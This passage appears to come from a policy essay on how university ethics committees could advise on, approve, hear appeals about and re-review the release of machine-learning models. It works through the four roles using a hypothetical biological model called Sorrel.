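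Better guidance would not fix the timing problem. Bernstein and colleagues object that conferences can enforce such a requirement only at the end of the research, after the team has chosen its data and methods. The model's weights may also be public by then. A statement can still warn later users about a model's limits. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants ethics committees to ask for similar statements earlier, when there is more time to act on them.

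### Four possible roles

An ethics body could advise researchers, approve their plans to release a model, hear appeals from people refused access, or review a model again when its use changes. These jobs need very different resources.

| Role | Powers | Money | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising researchers | A right to see plans and ask questions | Some staff time | A broad panel, with specialists on call |
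| Approving release plans | Authority to delay a grant payment or the posting of weights | Paid reviewers, and funds for hosting where the body requires it | Machine learning, the scientific field and misuse |
| Hearing appeals | Access to the gatekeeper's file; authority to reverse a refusal | Caseworkers for as long as the model is restricted | Fair procedure, checking of credentials, some security advice |
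| Reviewing a change of use | Notice of the change; authority to suspend access or require tests | Funding for years after the grant ends | The new field of use, and statistics |

An advisory role for ethics bodies is the easiest to defend. Stanford and the German commissions already give advice, which does little damage to academic freedom and alerts researchers who haven't thought about misuse. But it won't stop a researcher who has considered the risk and wants to publish anyway.

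Approving release plans would add the most security for the money. The best arrangement would have one review when a team collects its data and another at publication, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes for high-risk research. Most models would pass the second review with a short form. A committee would examine the few with capabilities that could be misused and choose between open weights, managed access and hosting. The funder would have to make approval a condition of the grant, because non-binding advice can't stop a determined laboratory. The funder would also have to pay for hosting, or the committee would be ordering a university to provide a service it can't afford.

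Ethics committees are less obviously suited to hearing appeals. They are used to giving reasons, and they don't sell the models, but a university's own committee would be judging its colleagues and might have to rule in favour of a rival laboratory. A shared committee would be more independent. Fifteen Bavarian universities already run one, mainly to save resources, and a similar body could hear appeals for a whole region. It would probably begin with academic models, because a company such as OpenAI would have to agree to be bound by its decisions or be compelled by law.

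Ethics bodies would be worst at reviewing changes of use. A committee would have to know about the change, and a company has no reason to tell a university what it has done with a downloaded model. The committee would then need to understand hospital wards or benefit claims as well as virology. The organisation that deploys the model is much better placed to assess the effects, and the EU will eventually require many deployers to do so. An ethics body could still usefully review changes of use for models that remain on a server, where the host can see a new use or make users declare it.

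All four roles would need more money than committees have now. Members of the German commissions do the work as part of their ordinary duties, without extra pay, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that universities rarely provide enough administrative help. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants funders to pay for staff time and outside experts. Stanford HAI suggests that the NSF might save time by adding one or two reviewers to its existing panels instead of setting up a separate process.

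### Sorrel and the four roles

Suppose the university that built Sorrel had an ethics body with all four roles. It would first hear of the project when the laboratory applied to take blood from 600 volunteers. If an adviser asked what the team would do with the measurements, they would learn about the model and could then ask who would receive the weights and why so few volunteers were over sixty. Recruiting older people would still be fairly cheap at that point. The laboratory might refuse, but it would be making the choice deliberately.

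Three years later, the student wants to post the weights. The laboratory won't submit the manuscript to the journal until spring, so a four-week review would cause little delay. With help from a virologist and someone who understands how others could retrain the model, the committee could let the team publish its code while keeping the new measurements and the weights on a server. The committee might overestimate or underestimate the danger. If it was too cautious, it could still release the weights later, but it could not recall them once they were public.

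Appeals would matter only if the committee had restricted the model. The public health laboratory with the unreliable email server could then ask someone other than the student to review its case, and would have a good chance of winning. The start-up would be harder to help, because an appeal panel would see the same vague website and letter from a co-founder, and would be no better than the student at recognising a front company.

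A year after the model's release, the company wants to use it to score hospital patients. If the company can download the weights, the committee will probably learn about the product from an advertisement and can only write a letter. If the model is on a server, the company needs permission to train it on clinic records, and the committee can insist on a test with real patients first. In either case, the regional health agency buys the finished score from the company and never deals with the university. By then, the committee can protect the older residents only if it has already required the laboratory to publish its volunteers' ages and the company to pass that information on.
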